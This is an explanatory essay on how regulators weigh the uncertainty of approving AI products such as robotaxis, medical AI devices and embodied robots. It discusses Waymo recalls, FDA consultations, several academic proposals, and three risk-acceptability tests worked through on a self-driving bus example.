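Suppose a fault injures one person every ten million miles in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. If the company needs eight weeks to notice the fault, four to diagnose it and two to install a software update, the fleet will drive 28 million miles in that time and the fault will injure about 2.8 people. If the repair required a garage visit instead, with an average wait of 40 weeks, the figure would be about 10.4, so the software update prevents most of the harm. But cutting installation from two weeks to one day would only reduce the figure from 2.8 to about 2.4, whereas noticing the fault in four weeks instead of eight would reduce it to 2.0.

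Companies can often shorten the wait by restricting a product before they understand the fault. This was the fastest and most dependable step in both the flood and freeway cases, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. The restriction slows passengers' journeys, but restricting a device that has no substitute would do much more harm. A hospital that switches off a cancer detector misses the cancers the detector would have found, so the hospital needs better evidence before acting.

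The freeway case is the clearest evidence that software can be hard to correct. Waymo could send out new code within days, but more than seven months after the first incident in Phoenix it still had no final remedy. Each update also creates another version that can behave in unforeseen ways, as the release behind the school bus recall did. The fleet is also growing. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles and the November recall, about seven months later, covered 4,488, an increase of 18%, so the same delay in noticing a fault now exposes more people to it.

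Late detection is easiest to accept when a fault does limited harm, gives frequent warning signs and stops as soon as the company acts, as might be the case with a car that brakes too sharply at junctions. A device that misses cancers doesn't meet these conditions, even if its maker can replace the software quickly, because the hospital still has to find the patients whose scans the old version wrongly marked as clear. It can do that only if it has kept the scans and a record of which version analysed them.

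## How much uncertainty should a regulator accept before approval?

Some dangerous behaviour appears only in use, so a regulator has to decide how much uncertainty to accept before approving a product. If it approves the product too early, a hidden fault may injure people, but if it waits, people go on suffering injuries that the product would have prevented. The injuries from waiting are harder to see because nobody can tell which ones earlier approval would have prevented. Burton and McDermid note that monitoring is also unlikely to show when developers have left out safe and useful behaviour because they could not justify enough confidence in it.

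### A person behind every high-risk decision

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety test is useful only if a causal theory connects its result to later behaviour. If a car protects its occupants in a crash at 50 km/h, Newton's second law gives regulators reason to expect it to protect them at lower speeds too. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind most recent AI.

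One example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with three dangerous requests and three harmless ones. All three dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help", and none of the harmless ones do. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" passes this test, but it may still answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

Stanovsky and colleagues would prohibit autonomous AI wherever a malfunction would be too serious, for example in medical devices. A human operator would have to oversee the system's decisions and take responsibility for them, however well the model had done in tests. For games, spam filters and other uses with an acceptable risk, warning labels like those on cigarettes would be enough. Regulators would decide which uses belong in each group.

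One objection is that drugs and cars are uncertain too. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that when a drug does harm, scientists can correct their theory of how it works, but deep learning has no theory to correct. This reply is only partly convincing, because regulators have approved drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood. A trial on representative patients can show how often a drug does harm without explaining why. Physical theory can also mislead. In the 1990s, American airbags killed children and small adults in low-speed crashes that they would probably have survived without an airbag. Nearly 300 people had died this way by 2008, although airbags saved many thousands of others.

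The argument is stronger when the tests do not represent later use, for instance after a maker has retrained its model or sold it to a different kind of hospital. The proposal is also more practical for some products than others. A doctor can check a marked scan before acting on it, but nobody can approve each movement of a car's steering wheel, so the proposal would effectively ban driverless cars.

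It also depends on people who really check. Stanovsky and colleagues worry that operators could become a "rubber stamp", and the record of human supervision justifies that worry. Some of the people who would do the checking also do not want the responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to hold the makers responsible, because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

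### A safety case that changes with the evidence

Burton and McDermid also doubt that anyone can complete the safety argument for a complex system before it is in use. But they would allow limited use if the maker keeps checking that argument. The maker would choose risk indicators before deployment and set target values for them, perhaps based on an older system. The maker's safety case would state how far each assumption can be wrong before the maker has to review it.

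A robotaxi company might assume in its safety case that remote assistants answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds. If the share fell to 95%, the company would have to add staff or withdraw some cars, and then revise the safety case. Tracking this share would reveal the weakness that the San Francisco blackout exposed, but only if somebody watched it minute by minute, because a monthly average could have looked normal despite the blackout.

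Burton and McDermid give regulators three options when no suitable standard exists for a product: restrict the product until existing standards cover it, accept an argument that other measures make it equally safe, or prohibit it. They concede that prohibition might seem "draconian".

The proposal covers machine learning only for specific tasks in a well-defined context. It excludes end-to-end systems on the grounds that they need much more research and public debate. It therefore offers no route to approval for Tesla's end-to-end driver assistance.

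### The costs of delay

Companies put more weight on the harm that continues while a regulator waits. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. For a fleet that drives two million miles a week, a year's delay would therefore mean roughly 300 more injury crashes. This assumes that the cars would have been just as safe a year earlier, which a regulator could not have known at the time.

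In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared safety thresholds for allowing automated cars. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. But a regulator would have to establish that the cars were 10% safer, and demonstrating a difference that small takes an enormous number of miles.

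The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA that a framework for generative AI that is "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. It wants the FDA to demand more evidence as the risk increases. It also wants assessors to count both the patients sent for care they do not need and those not sent for care they do need. AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, told the US health department that barriers in regulation, insurance coverage and data privacy slow the adoption of AI devices and limit patients' access.

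The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, a pilot scheme called TEMPO already exempts some companies from authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. Lenz says the FDA's device centre has suggested such an exchange before, for devices whose effectiveness was in doubt, but has been reluctant to make one in practice. Lenz adds that the FDA may need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring.

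Device makers are less keen on new monitoring duties. In comments on an earlier FDA consultation, AdvaMed warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could undermine both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes the industry's view that current rules are sufficient. AdvaMed is right that one monitoring scheme will not suit every device. But if monitoring stays as it is, regulators cannot use it to justify approving devices on weaker evidence.

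Hospitals and doctors are less satisfied with the current rules. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that some risks may emerge only after deployment and that monitoring has gaps, according to 24x7. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the American College of Radiology wants the FDA to update its approval routes, while AdvaMed thinks the agency's existing powers are adequate. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that makers should ensure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening".

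Nearly all these groups, and the American Medical Association (AMA), ask for oversight "based on risk", but they disagree about which risks matter and who should measure them.

### Certification for AI with a body

Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to certify "embodied AI", such as robots and driverless cars, before the public uses it. The maker would have to disclose how the system was trained, how it performed in safety tests and where it is meant to operate. Regulators could then make it illegal to use the system anywhere else. Requirements would depend on the risk, so an autonomous limousine would face harder tests than a robotic toy. A stricter version would allow only systems with quantitative proof of safety.

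A machine that moves can injure someone immediately and irreversibly, for example during surgery. Future robots will also enter homes, schools and shops, where they will face a wider range of situations than a car does on the road. Laboratories that now test a product's materials and locks cannot be expected to judge how such a robot will behave.

Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that few reliable benchmarks for embodied AI exist, so a regulator that began certifying robots now would have little to measure them against. Stanovsky and colleagues would argue that even good results on a better benchmark would not show how a robot will behave in a new home. A certificate could still be useful if it limited the robot to certain places and tasks, because an inspector can check those limits without predicting everything the robot will do.

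Perlo and colleagues also consider reasons for less regulation. Batteries and mechanical limits restrict what robots can do for now, and some companies may compete on safety. But they expect that pressure to sell quickly will also work against safety.

### Three tests for one bus

Regulators have several tests for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and a product can pass one and fail another. Suppose a country's city buses injure 300 people a year, 280 outside the bus and 20 standing passengers. A self-driving system would prevent 100 of these injuries, but it sometimes brakes hard for no reason, which would cause 10 injuries of a new kind among standing passengers. The total would fall to 210.

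A regulator could require the system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses a version of this test, with "careful and competent" drivers as the standard. The system is clearly safer than today's drivers, but some of them are tired or distracted, so it could still fail this test. It would fail if careful drivers would injure only 180 people a year. A stricter version compares the system with a careful driver in each situation. The system sometimes brakes hard on an empty road, which a careful driver would hardly ever do, so it would fail this version even if it injured fewer than 180 people a year.

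British safety law requires a company to reduce risk **as far as reasonably practicable**, which means taking a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a second sensor would prevent eight of the ten new injuries for £400,000 a year. If preventing an injury is worth £100,000, the benefit is £800,000 a year, so the company must fit the sensor, even though the system already prevents 100 injuries elsewhere. If the sensor cost £40 million a year, or 50 times the benefit, the company could leave it out.

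**Better on average, with no group worse off.** The system reduces injuries by 90 a year overall. But if only five of the 100 injuries it prevents are among standing passengers, their total rises from 20 to 25 and the system fails this standard. If 15 are, their total falls to 15 and the system passes.

| Test | The bus passes if | The bus fails if |
|---|---|---|
| At least as safe as a competent human | The standard is today's average driver | The standard is a careful driver |
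| Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable | Every further precaution costs far too much for what it would prevent | The company has not fitted the £400,000 sensor |
| Better on average, with no group worse off | Standing passengers gain too | Injuries to standing passengers rise from 20 to 25 |

Burton and McDermid describe a more permissive French principle called GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The bus easily meets this standard because GAMAB allows gains for pedestrians to offset losses for passengers. However, Burton and McDermid warn that comparing human errors directly with systematic errors by machines may not be ethically tolerable.

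A regulator need not ban a system that fails a test. Airbags improved safety on average but put some children at greater risk. American regulators kept them but allowed less forceful airbags, told parents to put children in the back seat, and later required systems that adapt to the person in the seat. Similarly, the bus company could fit the sensor or run the system only when every passenger has a seat.

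### What the disagreement depends on

All three tests are easy to apply in the example because the numbers are given. Before approval, a regulator would have only estimates of the 100 and the 10. The four proposals differ mainly in how they deal with that uncertainty.

How much uncertainty a regulator should accept depends heavily on how quickly somebody would notice a mistake. Suppose the bus system prevents 100 injuries a year, and the regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that it causes 10 new ones a year and a 20% chance that it causes 600. A two-year trial that harms nobody would show which is true. Waiting for the result gives up an average net reduction of 144 injuries (0.8 × 90 × 2). Approving now risks the bad case, in which the buses cause 500 more injuries a year than they prevent. That risk adds an average of 100 injuries (0.2 × 500) for each year before somebody notices and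 withdraws the buses.

| Time needed to notice the bad case | Average result of approving now instead of waiting |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 94 fewer injuries |
| 17 months | About the same |
| 2 years | 56 more injuries |

The case for early access is strongest for products whose failures are easy to detect. Waymo restricted its cars on the day one of them drove into a flood, but a hospital may take years to discover that a device is missing more cancers. Regulators can judge how easily failures will be detected partly from how long makers took to notice past faults and whether hospitals can find out which of a device's answers were wrong.

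Monitoring helps much less with failures that affect many units at once. Suppose a faulty update to the bus system has a 1% chance each year of injuring 1,000 people on the same day. This also averages 10 injuries a year, but there is a 90% chance that ten years would pass without any. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing about this risk from a good record in use. It would need to know how many buses share the same software, supplier or control centre, and whether the company has tested what happens when one of these fails. It could also require the company to install each update on a few buses first.

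Irreversible harm is central to Perlo and colleagues' case for certification. Correcting a surgical robot's software cannot restore a healthy organ it has removed. Stanovsky and colleagues use thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, to show why penalties and lawsuits afterwards are not enough. But whether a system has a body is a poor guide to whether the harm it causes is permanent. A patient can die because a diagnostic program missed a tumour, while a slow cleaning robot may only break a vase. Records of how severe past injuries were, and how much time people had to correct an error, would be a better basis for deciding which products need certification.

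People also disagree about who may be asked to carry a risk. A patient may accept an experimental device in the hope of getting better, but a pedestrian gains much less from a stranger's driverless car and has not agreed to the risk. Injury figures for separate groups would show which groups are worse off, but this is hard to establish when the groups are small. A rise from 20 to 25 injuries among standing passengers in a single year could easily be chance. The law can at least decide who pays for injuries. Perlo and colleagues point to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which makes an authorised company legally responsible while a car drives itself. Stanovsky and colleagues would put more of the responsibility on the human operator, which the healthcare providers are resisting.

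Early approval is also easier to defend if people already use something known to be worse. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers on the same streets, but most new robots have no such baseline. Perlo and colleagues cite reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, so regulators should not assume that automation is safer. A hospital can run a medical device in "shadow mode", where it analyses real patients' data but nobody acts on its answers. The hospital can then compare those answers with its doctors' decisions without putting patients at risk, although this does not show how the doctors would behave if they relied on the device.

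When a regulator delays approving a product, people sometimes use one that no regulator has examined. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while companies wait for clearer rules. Many people use general chatbots, which the FDA does not review as medical devices. At an FDA advisory meeting, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use large language models said they had used one for mental health. If the FDA delays a well-tested therapy device, some potential patients will use one of those chatbots instead.
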